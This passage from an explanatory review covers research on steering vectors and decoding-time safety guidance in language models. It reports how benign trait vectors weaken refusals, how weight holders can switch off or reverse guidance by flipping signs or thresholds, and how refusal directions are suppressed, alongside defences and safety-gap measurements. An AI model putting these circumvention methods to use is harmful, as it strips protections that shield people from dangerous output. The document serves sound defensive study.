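On four sets of harmful requests, the share of Llama's answers that offered a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%. However, 18.0% of the alternatives were unsafe, up from 8.6%. Because the steered model also offered alternatives more often, the share of all answers containing an unsafe alternative rose from about 2% to 13%. The method did not improve results overall on Qwen2.5, which already offered alternatives to most harmful requests.

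### Larger models and reasoning models

Sheng and colleagues didn't test AlphaSteer on reasoning models or on any model with more than 9 billion weights. Canesse and colleagues ran a supplementary test on Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model, but their main results are for models with 3 to 8 billion weights.

Two papers report results for fixed vectors in reasoning models. *Self-Guard* (2026) reports that a safety vector consistently raised the probability of refusal across model sizes and attacks, once the model had begun to consider safety. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests a refusal direction taken from a model trained to resist jailbreaks. Adding it to the original version of Phi-4-reasoning, an open model from Microsoft, made the model refuse 72.4% of jailbreaks and 35.7% of harmless prompts. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open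 reasoning model, refused 53% of jailbreaks with the direction added, but its outputs for harmless prompts failed a manual check.

A refusal direction can therefore work in a reasoning model, but it also worsens responses to harmless requests, as it does in ordinary chat models. These experiments used fixed vectors, so they don't show whether AlphaSteer's matrix would reduce this side effect.

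## How steering for other purposes weakens refusals

Operators also steer models for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as reducing flattery or getting answers in a fixed format. The steering vector for such a trait may point partly away from refusal. If it does, an operator who adds it makes the model easier to jailbreak without meaning to, and ordinary capability tests seldom detect this.

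### Measuring the overlap

The overlap is the cosine similarity between the two vectors, which CAST also uses for its condition. CAST's formula drops the sign, but the sign matters here. The similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the two-number example from the previous section, the refusal direction r was (5, 0). Suppose an operator computes the vector v = (−3, 4) for some other trait. Its similarity to r is −15/(5 × 5) = −0.6. Adding v to the refused prompt at (8, −1) moves it to (5, 3). The prompt now has the same value along the refusal direction as the answered prompt at (5, 0), so the model may well answer it. Adding the vector (3, 4), which has a similarity of 0.6 to r, would have moved the same prompt further into refusal.

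### An audit of nine traits

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in six chat models: Llama-2 7B, Gemma 7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They chose nine traits with no explicit link to refusal, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), openness and self-awareness. For each trait, they gave the model multiple-choice questions, once with the answer that shows the trait and once with the opposite answer. The steering vector is the average difference between the model's activations in the two cases.

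They then gave each model the harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, at steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Some requests were unmodified, and others included one of two simple attacks, which either dictate the first sentence of the answer or forbid the language of refusal.

Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. On plain requests the change was usually below 15 points, so most of the harm appeared only under attack. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made the models easier to jailbreak, as expected of traits that make a model more agreeable. Less predictably, steering towards self-awareness also weakened refusals, while steering towards cooperation with other AI systems strengthened them.

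Li and colleagues compared each vector's effect with its similarity to the refusal direction. They first calculated how much attack success changes per unit of steering strength:

slope = (attack success at 1.5 − attack success at −1.5) / 3

For each model, they then fitted a line that predicts the slope from the cosine similarity. The table shows the share of the variance in the slopes that cosine similarity explains.

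| Model | Dictated opening | Refusal language forbidden | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 87% | 94% | 90% |
| Gemma 7B | 87% | 64% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2% | 88% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85% | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91% | 98% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88% | 91% | 84% |

When the attack dictated the opening, similarity accounted for at least 85% of the variance in five of the six models. Attack success rose with vectors pointing away from refusal and fell with those pointing towards it. The exception was Qwen2.5 3B, where steering changed attack success by only 1.4 points on average, leaving little for a linear fit to explain. A bigger weakness is that each fit uses only nine vectors, so one or two extreme ones can largely determine it.

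The line was steeper for larger Qwen models under both attacks, and Li and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more sensitive to the overlap. But this trend did not appear with plain requests. Cosine similarity also ignores a vector's length, so longer vectors in the larger models could explain part of the difference.

The damage would be easy to miss. Li and colleagues checked general ability for three traits, and steering changed Qwen2.5 14B's MMLU score by at most 3.2 points. An operator who measured over-refusal might see an improvement, because the self-awareness vector also made the Qwen models refuse fewer harmless requests.

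### Removing the harmful part of a vector

If the overlap does the harm, subtracting it should help. Let r̂ be the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The part of v that has nothing in common with it is

v⊥ = v − (v · r̂) r̂

In the example, (−3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Adding this to the refused prompt at (8, −1) gives (8, 3), which is as far along the refusal direction as before.

In the real models, Li and colleagues found that this removed only a small part of the effect. The average change in attack success, counting rises and falls alike, shrank by 11 to 25%, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5 14B with a dictated opening, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

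The overlap predicts the harm well, but removing it does little to reduce the harm. A model probably has several directions that affect refusal, and a vector that opposes one of them tends to oppose the others too. Overlap with a single direction would then be a good indicator of the problem but only a minor part of the cause. Li and colleagues add that later layers may recreate the part that the operator removed.

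In a follow-up, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) use a program to find the harmful part of each trait vector instead of assuming that it matches the refusal direction. The program learns one direction to subtract from each vector. Subtracting it is meant to keep refusals of harmful requests at least as likely as in the unsteered model, under the limits that the steered trait stays close to its original strength and refusals of harmless requests don't become more likely.

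The next table gives the average attack success rate over three traits and seven conditions (plain requests and six kinds of attack), followed by the worst single result.

| Version | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5% / 43.5% | 9.0% / 20.6% | 1.5% / 4.7% |
| Original vector | 35.0% / 63.5% | 26.8% / 59.5% | 12.5% / 51.2% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% / 61.4% | 18.8% / 35.9% | 10.8% / 51.4% |
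| Learned direction removed | 15.7% / 29.5% | 7.5% / 20.3% | 2.3% / 8.3% |

Subtracting the learned direction brought attack success close to the unsteered level or below it, including for three kinds of attack not used in training. On average, the vectors kept 88% of their intended effect on Qwen2.5 14B and slightly more than 100% on the other two models. False refusals on XSTest were at most 3.2 points above the unsteered level. This result depended on the two limits. When Li and Kasneci dropped both for one vector on Llama, false refusals rose by 50 points.

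Most of the harm therefore doesn't come from the part of the vector that produces the trait. But the repair has to be learned separately for each vector, which took about 90 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor for the two smaller models. The directions learned for different traits were related but far from identical, with similarities between 0.24 and 0.84. Subtracting the average of three of them from a new vector, for sycophancy, reduced the rise in attack success only from 10.6 points to 4.7.

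The follow-up also shows that reversing a vector's sign doesn't always reverse its effect on safety. On Llama-3.1 8B, steering towards the three traits raised attack success, and steering away from them often did too. Under the attack that forbids refusal language, attack success rose by an average of 36.7 points at a strength of 1.5 and 13.2 points at −1.5. Because it rose in both directions, a straight line like the one in the earlier audit can't describe how it changes with steering strength.

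### Vectors for compliance and JSON output

The traits in the audit came from research on AI behaviour, but in *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied steering vectors for two traits that a company might want. The first vector makes a model more willing to comply, so that it refuses fewer harmless requests. They paired each of 100 everyday instructions with a refusal and with a compliant reply, then found the main direction separating the two kinds of reply. The second vector makes the model write JSON, a text format that other programs can read. It is the average difference between the activations for 400 requests with and without an instruction to use JSON. They used no harmful text to compute either vector.

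Both did their job on all three models tested.

| Measure | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused, unsteered | 9% | 2% | 18% |
| Harmless requests refused, compliance vector | 6% | 0% | 1% |
| Answers in valid JSON, unsteered | 61% | 63% | 69% |
| Answers in valid JSON, JSON vector | 74% | 69% | 81% |

Xiong and colleagues then used the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, another public test set. Even without a jailbreak, both vectors raised the attack success rate on every model. The compliance vector raised Llama-3 8B's rate from 2% to 38.5%, or about 146 more harmful answers. The benefit was that the model refused two fewer of every hundred harmless requests. The JSON vector raised Llama-2 7B's attack success rate from 0% to 11.5%.

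The vectors also made automated jailbreaks more effective. One attack combines several persuasion techniques and keeps rewriting the request until the model complies. Against Llama-2 7B, it succeeded 77% of the time without steering, 95% with the compliance vector and 88.75% with the JSON vector. The attacker could only send text and had no access to the steering. Two other rewriting attacks also succeeded more often against the steered model, but the researchers tried them on only 50 requests, so the smallest increase, from 10% to 14%, is only two more successes.

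The compliance vector's result is not very surprising, because the vector is essentially a refusal vector with its sign changed, even though its examples were harmless. The JSON vector is more informative because a file format has no obvious connection with safety, but its effect is less certain. On a different set of harmful requests, it lowered the refusal rate by 2 to 15 points according to one automated judge and by 3 to 5 points according to another.

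### Why harmless vectors can change the opening

Xiong and colleagues trace the weakened refusals to the first few tokens of the response, where Qi and colleagues found that refusal training has most of its effect. A steering vector for compliance makes an agreeable opening more likely, and one for JSON output makes an opening bracket more likely. Either vector makes "I cannot" less likely, and the model then tends to continue as it began.

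The researchers checked this by comparing the next-token probabilities of the steered and unsteered models along 125 harmful answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them was largest in the first few tokens, then dropped quickly and levelled off. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the largest changes in the predictions may not be the ones that cause the harmful answers. Steering only the later tokens would be a more direct test.

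Steering may also interfere with how the model recognises harm. Xiong and colleagues plotted activations from a late layer of Llama-3 8B in two dimensions, and harmful and harmless prompts formed separate groups. The compliance vector moved 60.8% of the harmful prompts to the harmless side of the boundary, and the JSON vector moved 58.2%. Such plots distort distances, and the researchers treat this one as an illustration.

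A small change to the data used to compute the compliance vector removed most of the harm it caused. Xiong and colleagues computed a new version from 50 harmless requests paired with compliant replies and 50 harmful requests paired with refusals. On Llama-3 8B, the only model they tried this on, attack success on plain requests was 36% with the original vector, 5% with the new one and 4% without steering. Under the persuasion attack, the corresponding rates were 93%, 76% and 73%. The new vector still reduced refusals of harmless requests, from 2% without steering to 1%.

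### Vectors taken from a fine-tuned model

An operator can also compute a vector by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. The vector may carry over more from the fine-tuning than the intended skill. In 2025, researchers found that models fine-tuned on unsafe examples from one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could start to behave badly in unrelated areas. They called this emergent misalignment.

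Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a steering vector can have the same effect. They fine-tuned six open models on insecure code and recorded how this changed the models' activations on ordinary programming requests. They then amplified the average change and added it as a steering vector to the original models' activations while the models processed a request and began to answer. The table shows the share of 300 harmful requests from HEx-PHI that received a harmful and coherent answer.

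| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.3% | 21.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0% | 26.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0% | 28.7% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 4.3% | 32.7% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.7% | 6.7% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4.3% | 8.0% | 34.0% |

Steering did more harm than the fine-tuning it came from, both on this test set and on a second one. Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can be the more serious risk, but they had amplified the change from fine-tuning, so a stronger effect is expected. The steered models' harmful answers also contained less stray programming material than the fine-tuned models' answers, which would make them more usable.

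The effect depended on the content of the fine-tuning data. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports also weakened Qwen3.5 27B's refusals. A vector from fine-tuning on secure code produced no harmful answers on either test set, and nearly all its answers were coherent. But the model fine-tuned on secure code answered 15% of the HEx-PHI requests harmfully. A fine-tuned model and the vector computed from it therefore need separate safety tests.

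A low rate of harmful answers can also be misleading, because a model that is steered too strongly may stop producing usable text. As Cao and colleagues raised the steering strength in one experiment, the rate rose from 0.3% to 37.4% and then fell to zero. At the highest strength, only 4 of 313 answers were coherent.

Both test sets consist of direct harmful requests, so the experiments mainly measure weakened refusal. Emergent misalignment originally meant something broader, including harmful replies to innocent questions from models that could still refuse harmful requests. The results are weaker evidence for emergent misalignment in this broader sense.

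### Testing vectors together

Testing with plain harmful requests isn't enough to show that a new steering vector is safe. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) compared five ways of steering models to reduce over-refusal. The steered models largely kept their general abilities and still refused plain harmful requests, but they became much easier to jailbreak. This happened even when the steering was designed to preserve refusals.

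Adding the vector only under certain conditions doesn't guarantee safety either. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used the kind of condition introduced with CAST when steering Llama-3.1 8B to contradict its source material less often. The model still became partly jailbroken and more willing to agree with toxic statements. Across their experiments, the side effects depended on the combination of model, method and trait, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about another.

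Vectors that each preserve a refusal when added alone can also remove it when added together. In the two-number example, suppose the model refuses whenever the first number exceeds 6.5, halfway between the two averages. Adding either (−1, 2) or (−1, −2) to the refused prompt at (8, −1) lowers the first number to 7, and the model still refuses. Adding both lowers it to 6, and the model answers.

A trait vector may disable a safety layer even if it doesn't oppose refusal. The vector (0, 1) is perpendicular to the refusal direction. If the operator adds it before CAST checks its condition, the harmful prompt at (3, −1) moves to (3, 0). Its similarity to the condition vector drops from 0.71 to 0.45, below the threshold of 0.5, so CAST no longer steers it towards refusal. AlphaSteer's matrix would still push the prompt towards refusal, but by (3, 0) instead of (5, 0). Checking the new vector's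 overlap with the refusal direction would not have revealed either problem.

The operator therefore needs to run jailbreak tests on the model with the same vectors and safety layers that users will encounter. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating these tests whenever the vector, its strength or the model layers where it acts change. If users can switch five trait vectors on and off, there are 32 combinations to test, even at a single strength each, so the operator may have to offer only the few it has tested.

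## Why guidance can be switched off or reversed

All these methods run inside the decoding loop, and anyone who has the model's weights can run a different loop. They can get around a safeguard in three ways. They can switch guidance off by running the model without the guidance layer. They can reverse it by keeping the layer's formula but changing its sign, so that it favours what it was meant to suppress. They can also tamper with the model, changing its weights or internal computation to remove a safeguard that training put there.

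Switching guidance off removes only the protection it added, while reversal and tampering can also undo refusals the model learned in training. With steering vectors, reversal and tampering overlap because both change the model's activations.

### Switching off needs no skill

A guidance layer consists of program code and usually an extra file, such as a safety expert, a steering vector or a classifier. The weights of an open model contain neither. Ordinary software for running language models loads the weights and generates text without the layer unless someone adds it, so anyone who has the weights can run the unguided model without removing anything.

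Each formula also has a parameter value at which it has no effect. As Einbinder and colleagues note, the exponential rule leaves the probabilities unchanged at λ = 0. SafeDecoding does the same at α = 0, and a value filter with a threshold of 0 blocks nothing. Methods with several parts keep some guidance even when the subtraction strength is zero. Adversarial Contrastive Decoding still uses its trained safe prompt, and SafeInfer still applies its steering vector. Leaving out the whole guidance layer removes these parts too.

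When guidance is switched off, the protection that remains depends on the model's weights. Without SafeDecoding, Vicuna has no protection against the GCG attack, while Llama 2 still resists about two thirds of attempts. Without AlphaSteer, Gemma 2 9B refuses only about a quarter of jailbreaks and Llama-3.1 8B about half. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights should look at these unguided figures.

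A developer could build the simplest kind of guidance, a fixed steering vector, into the model. The vector adds the same numbers at every token, so the developer could store it in the weights as a constant that ordinary software would apply automatically. Someone would then have to tamper with the model to remove the vector, rather than switch it off. This is only a small obstacle if the developer has already released the model without the vector, because anyone can keep using the earlier version.

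### The sign in the formula

Guidance makes a model safer by measuring which tokens or activations are safer and favouring them. The same measure identifies the less safe ones, so reversing the sign of the guidance strength makes the program favour those instead.

In the earlier two-token example, token A had a probability of 0.7 and a value of 0.2, and token B had a probability of 0.3 and a value of 0.9. At λ = −5, the exponential rule gives:

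A: 0.7 × exp(−1.0) = 0.2575

B: 0.3 × exp(−4.5) = 0.0033

Dividing by the total, 0.2608, gives A a probability of 0.987 and B 0.013.

| λ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Average value of the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.066 | 0.934 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.41 |
| −5 | 0.987 | 0.013 | 0.21 |

The odds of B against A are 33 times higher at λ = 5 than without guidance, and 33 times lower at λ = −5. The average value rises by 0.44 at λ = 5 but falls by only 0.20 at λ = −5, because the unguided model already preferred A and the average can't drop below A's value. However, V applies only when the unguided model writes the rest of the answer. If the program also reversed the guidance at later steps, the chance of a safe ending would generally be lower than 0.21.

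Xu and colleagues allow only α ≥ 0 in SafeDecoding's formula, but the formula can also be computed with a negative α. This raises the probability of every token to which the expert assigns a lower probability than the original model does. In the earlier example, "Sure" would become more likely and "I" less likely.

Steering vectors work the same way. In the example with two numbers per activation, a strength of 0.5 moved an answered prompt halfway to refusal, to (5.5, −1). A strength of −0.5 would move the refused prompt at (8, −1) to the same point.

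Sheng and colleagues warn in AlphaSteer's ethics statement that someone could in principle fit the matrix Δ to −r instead of r, and so make jailbreaks or backdoor attacks easier. The sign argument applies here too. The exact solution for Δ is proportional to its target, so changing the target's sign changes the sign of the whole matrix. In the two-number example, the harmful prompt would move from (3, −1) to (0.5, −1), away from refusal, while the harmless prompt would stay at (4, 2). The reversed method would still have little effect on harmless requests, which is what makes AlphaSteer attractive to operators.

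Changing a vector's sign reverses the change it makes to the activations. Its effect on the model's answers is less predictable, as Li and Kasneci's work with trait vectors showed, and needs to be tested separately.

### Thresholds and conditions

The weight holder could also reverse value-filtered decoding. Since it has no guidance strength to make negative, they would change its rule to keep the tokens below the threshold c instead of those above it. With c = 0.5, the program would then always choose A in the example above.

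A reversed filter can reject every token. If A had a value of 0.8 and B 0.9, for example, neither would be below 0.5, so the reversed filter would have nothing left to choose from. For the ordinary filter, Einbinder and colleagues assume that at least one possible token always passes. The exponential rule doesn't need such an assumption because it reweights tokens without barring any, so it always returns a usable set of probabilities.

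The condition in CAST is just as easy to change. Lee and colleagues already treat the direction of its comparison as an ordinary setting, so reversing it is part of normal use. Setting a condition that is never met switches the guidance off. For example, cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so a rule that requires a value above 1 never applies the vector.

A condition controls only when the steering vector is applied. Making it more accurate spares more harmless requests but gives no extra protection against someone who has the model's weights, because they can still reverse the vector's sign. Calibrating the threshold in value-filtered decoding gives no extra protection against them either, because the method's guarantee assumes that the program uses that threshold.

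These settings do matter against an attacker who can only send text and so can't edit them.

### Does publishing the parts help a misuser?

Although a published safety expert or refusal vector is easy to reverse, for most methods publishing it gives misusers little extra help, because anyone with the public model can produce a similar one. SafeDecoding's expert took less than a minute to fine-tune. Lee and colleagues computed their refusal vector without any harmful text, using public everyday instructions followed by typical openings of refusals and compliant answers. They report that most of their experiments take no more than an hour to repeat, with most of that time spent searching for the condition's settings.

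Publishing a vector might still help people who couldn't compute one themselves. But withholding it would hardly slow anyone down, because software that removes refusals automatically is already in circulation, as Brugere, Jiang and colleagues note in *INSEP* (2026). Publishing it also lets other operators use and check the protection.

The value classifier takes more work to reproduce, since its training took 80,000 to 120,000 labelled answers. Publishing the classifier would save that work for someone who wants to misuse it, but the classifier would still only rank continuations the model can already write.

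The case for secrecy is stronger for parts that encourage harmful answers without being reversed, such as SafeInfer's harmful copy of the model and the adversarial soft prompt in Adversarial Contrastive Decoding. An operator can publish the method while keeping these parts private.

Reversal also can't give a model knowledge it lacks. It changes which continuation the program picks, and if the model never learned how to do something, none of the possible continuations will explain it correctly. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) reports that MMLU scores fell slightly in three models after the refusal direction was suppressed, from 47.5% to 46.8% for Llama-2 7B, from 65.6% to 64.0% for Qwen2.5 3B and from 60.9% to 59.6% for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

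This result supports the point only weakly. MMLU consists of ordinary exam questions, which chat models seldom refuse, so removing refusals could hardly have raised the score. The experiment doesn't measure the safety gap, which is how much dangerous knowledge the refusals kept users from getting. Measuring it requires tests of dangerous capabilities.

Reversal also has little effect if the model rarely refuses, because an expert made from such a model probably differs little from the original, so the reversed difference is also small. Reversal therefore matters most for models with substantial refusal training, where it can weaken the refusal behavior trained into the weights as well as the added guidance.

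### Longer and more varied refusals

Suppressing the refusal direction in an ordinary chat model removes most of its refusals. Several research groups have tried to train models that keep refusing even when this direction is suppressed, and their results indicate how much tampering a safeguard in the weights can withstand.

Abu Shairah and colleagues suspected that refusals are easy to suppress because they are short and nearly identical. They fine-tuned three models on 4,289 harmful requests, each paired with a longer refusal that first describes the topic neutrally, then declines, then explains why. They also included 5,711 ordinary requests with helpful answers to preserve usefulness. They tested the models on 550 harmful questions from a separate collection, using the suppression that removed the most refusals while leaving at least 70% of answers coherent.

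| Model | Refusals before suppression | Refusals after suppression | Coherent answers after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100% | 20.7% | 100% |
| Llama-2 7B, longer refusals | 100% | 92.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, longer refusals | 100% | 90.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, longer refusals | 100% | 96.7% | 96.2% |

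Refusal rates fell by 78 to 80 percentage points in the ordinary models and by 3 to 9 in the retrained ones. Some of the retrained models' remaining refusals may be broken text, because the judge only sorted answers into safe and unsafe, and garbled text is usually safe. About 11% of the retrained Llama 2's answers were incoherent after suppression. Even if all of those counted as refusals, more than 80% of its answers would still be coherent refusals, so broken text can't explain most of the improvement. Suppression also damaged the retrained models' abilities more. The retrained Llama 2's MMLU score fell by 4.6 points, compared with 0.7 for the ordinary version.

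Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers an explanation for why uniform refusals are fragile. If every refusal in the training data starts with the same token, each example pushes the model's activations in much the same way. The result is a refusal mechanism concentrated in very few directions. Labunets measured this concentration with the stable rank, which is 1 when all the variation lies along a single direction and increases as it spreads over more. For the opening tokens in the training data, the stable rank is simply

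1 / (share of refusals that use the most common opening)

The stable rank of refusals' opening words is 1.25 if 80% of refusals begin with "I", and 16 if sixteen openings are equally common. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, the stable rank of the activations behind refusals was only about 1 to 3 for sets of 60 prompts. Refusals to many different requests therefore rely on nearly the same direction.

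To test whether varied wording makes refusals harder to suppress, Labunets fine-tuned OLMo-2 to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, changing only the number of different openings among the refusals. The questions were harmless so that training would create new refusals instead of strengthening old ones. During training, suppression cut the refusal rate by up to 55 percentage points with 8 openings and up to 37.5 points with 16. Activations also spread over more directions as the number of openings grew.

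On 40 questions, those two drops amount to 22 and 15 lost refusals, so the difference is seven questions in one small model. Labunets also estimated the refusal direction from the same questions used to test it, which favours the attacker, and considered removing only one direction at a time. Labunets says varied wording is unlikely to be a complete defence. The finding still fits the results of Abu Shairah and colleagues, because a refusal that opens by describing the topic will start differently for different requests.

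### Safety data in pretraining

A developer can also add safety material much earlier, while the model learns from its main collection of text. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared six versions of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights. One was trained on unfiltered text and one on text that a classifier rated safe. The other four added different combinations of unsafe passages rewritten as educational text, tags marking harmful material, and examples of refusals.

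The researchers tested these six versions and four widely used open models, each with and without suppression of the refusal direction. Every model received 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, and GPT-5 judged whether the model refused each one. Two people labelled the answers to ten of the requests for all 20 systems. They agreed in 195 of 200 cases, and GPT-5's labels correlated with theirs at about 0.98.

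Of the six versions, the one with all the ingredients lost the fewest refusals of harmful requests after suppression. The version with only safe and rewritten text refused the most harmful requests before suppression but lost many of those refusals afterwards. Adding tags or refusal examples reduced this loss. A high refusal rate in ordinary tests is therefore a poor guide to how many refusals will remain after suppression. The refusal rate for harmless requests stayed low throughout.

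Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is among the easiest safeguards to neutralise. Their comparison of six versions doesn't test this directly, because every version that added refusals also added rewritten text. The evidence for combining several kinds of safety data is better, but the study gives no error bars, and with only 50 harmful requests per model, each refusal rate has a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points.

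Among the four widely used models, Llama-3.3 lost the most refusals and Qwen3 lost none. The Qwen3 result is doubtful because Brugere and colleagues later tested the same 14-billion-weight model against a broader set of attacks, and it did poorly. Without any added defence, it had the second-lowest score of eight models on a measure that combines resistance with answer quality. The earlier experiment may have failed to find the direction that Qwen3 relies on, so a model's continued refusals after one suppression attempt may only mean that the test was weak.

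### More than one direction

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) trained models to keep several independent ways of refusing, so that a model would still refuse if one of them failed. In each of ten rounds, they found a direction the model relied on to refuse, blocked it and all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without them.

On Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. In a simpler version, where each round blocked only the latest direction, it rose to 97%. Both versions had learned several directions that could produce a refusal, but the simpler one let the model keep depending on the old ones.

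The training had already prepared the model to lose these ten directions, so removing them doesn't test what an attacker would do, which is look for a direction in the finished model. The last five were also almost inactive on harmful requests, so removing them made the test little harder. Coalson and Hong suggest that the model may have developed more complicated ways of refusing that a search for single directions doesn't detect.

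The training also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. Six attacks, tested on five models, had an average success rate of 1.6%. The effect on over-refusal varied by model. Llama 3 answered 92% of harmless XSTest prompts, down from 98%, while Llama 2 answered 46%, down from 72%.

Brugere and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, covering seven defences, five attacks and eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights. Their score multiplies resistance to harmful requests, the worst of three measures of answer quality, and the share of the original MMLU score that remained, so that a broken model can't rank first. One defence lowered the harm score on Llama-3.2 1B to 0.003, but the model then refused 86% of harmless requests.

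Their own defence, INSEP, makes harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart along the refusal direction while training the model to keep its usual answers. It averaged 0.80, compared with 0.56 for the next best defence and 0.47 for the undefended models. Each of the other six defences scored below the undefended model on at least one of the eight. ReFAT, which trains a model to keep refusing after it loses a refusal direction, scored below the undefended model on five.

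The comparison probably favours INSEP. The attacks estimated the refusal direction from prompts that largely overlapped with INSEP's training data, and the main ranking used the other defences' published settings. When Brugere and colleagues tuned those settings on Qwen2.5 7B, most defences improved, by as much as 0.32, but none matched INSEP. They don't claim INSEP would stop every attacker. They didn't test an attacker who searches for a new direction in the defended model, or further fine-tuning on harmful examples, which can change far more of the model than a single direction.

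## How guidance compares with safeguards built into open weights

Safeguards built into a model's weights take more effort to remove than guidance, which anyone who has the weights can leave out. For ordinary refusal training the extra effort is small, but it may be much larger when the developer kept dangerous material out of the training data.

### Four places to put a safeguard

Guidance sits outside the weights, as do guard models, which are separate models that screen requests and answers. Refusal training changes the weights so that the model declines to use knowledge it still has. Tamper-resistant training aims to make such changes hard to undo, and unlearning aims to erase the knowledge. A developer can also filter that knowledge out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it.

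The table compares what it takes to remove each one. The figure for refusal training comes from researchers who undid the refusals of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights, in 2023 work cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The figure for tamper-resistant training is from *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), and the one for filtering is from an experiment in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). A step is one update of the weights during training.

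| Safeguard | Where it is | What removal takes | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance, filters and guard models | Code and files beside the weights | Running the model without them | The model's own refusals |
| Refusal training | Weights | Less than $200 of computing for a 70B model | All the knowledge the refusals held back |
| Tamper-resistant training and unlearning | Weights | Dozens to several hundred steps in outside tests | Much of the knowledge they were meant to block |
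| Filtered pretraining data | Knowledge missing from the weights | More than 10,000 steps in one study (disputed) | Whatever the model learns later or reads in its input |

### Measuring the safety gap

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured the safety gap, which is the difference in a model's dangerous capability with and without its safeguards. It tested open models from two families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion weights.

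A direct test would ask for dangerous instructions and have experts check the answers, but publishing such a test would itself be dangerous. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore measured two things separately. Compliance is the share of 283 requests about biological weapons that the model answers instead of refusing. Accuracy is the model's score on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of harmless questions on subjects close to weapons research. They then multiplied the two:

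dangerous capability = compliance × accuracy

Llama-3.2 3B, for example, had an accuracy of 0.66. It complied with 3% of the requests with its safeguards and 85% without them. Multiplying each rate by the accuracy gives 0.02 and 0.56, a gap of 0.54.

The table gives the results for biology. The researchers tried several ways of removing safeguards, and the figures are for whichever produced the highest compliance.

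| Model | Compliance, with → without safeguards | Accuracy, with → without | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 2% → 67% | 57% → 56% | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 3% → 85% | 66% → 66% | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0% → 98% | 73% → 74% | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 18% → 99% | 82% → 82% | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 3% → 80% | 85% → 85% | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% → 66% | 51% → 54% | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 75% → 92% | 67% → 65% | 0.10 |
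| Qwen2.5 7B | 43% → 99% | 75% → 74% | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20% → 100% | 81% → 81% | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21% → 98% | 84% → 84% | 0.65 |

Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, so refusal training had hidden the knowledge without reducing it. Removal also did little damage to the models overall. Only the smallest Qwen model lost more than five points in answer quality on trivia questions.

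Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow. The overall trend supports this, but the gap doesn't widen with every increase in size. In the table, the gap for Llama peaks at 8 billion weights. The 70B model already answered 18% of the requests with its safeguards in place, and the most effective removal technique wasn't available for the 405B model. With one technique that the researchers applied to all five sizes, the gaps were 0.32, 0.45, 0.53, 0.49 and 0.65.

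For Qwen, dangerous capability without safeguards rose from 0.60 in the 1.5B model to 0.81 in the 32B model, but with safeguards it fell from 0.50 to 0.16. More than half of the increase in the gap therefore comes from the larger model refusing more often, which is reassuring. The smallest Qwen models have almost no gap because they refused so little.

These results show why testing only the finished model is misleading. Llama-3.1 405B and Llama-3.2 1B look about equally safe with safeguards, scoring 0.03 and 0.01, but they score 0.68 and 0.38 without them.

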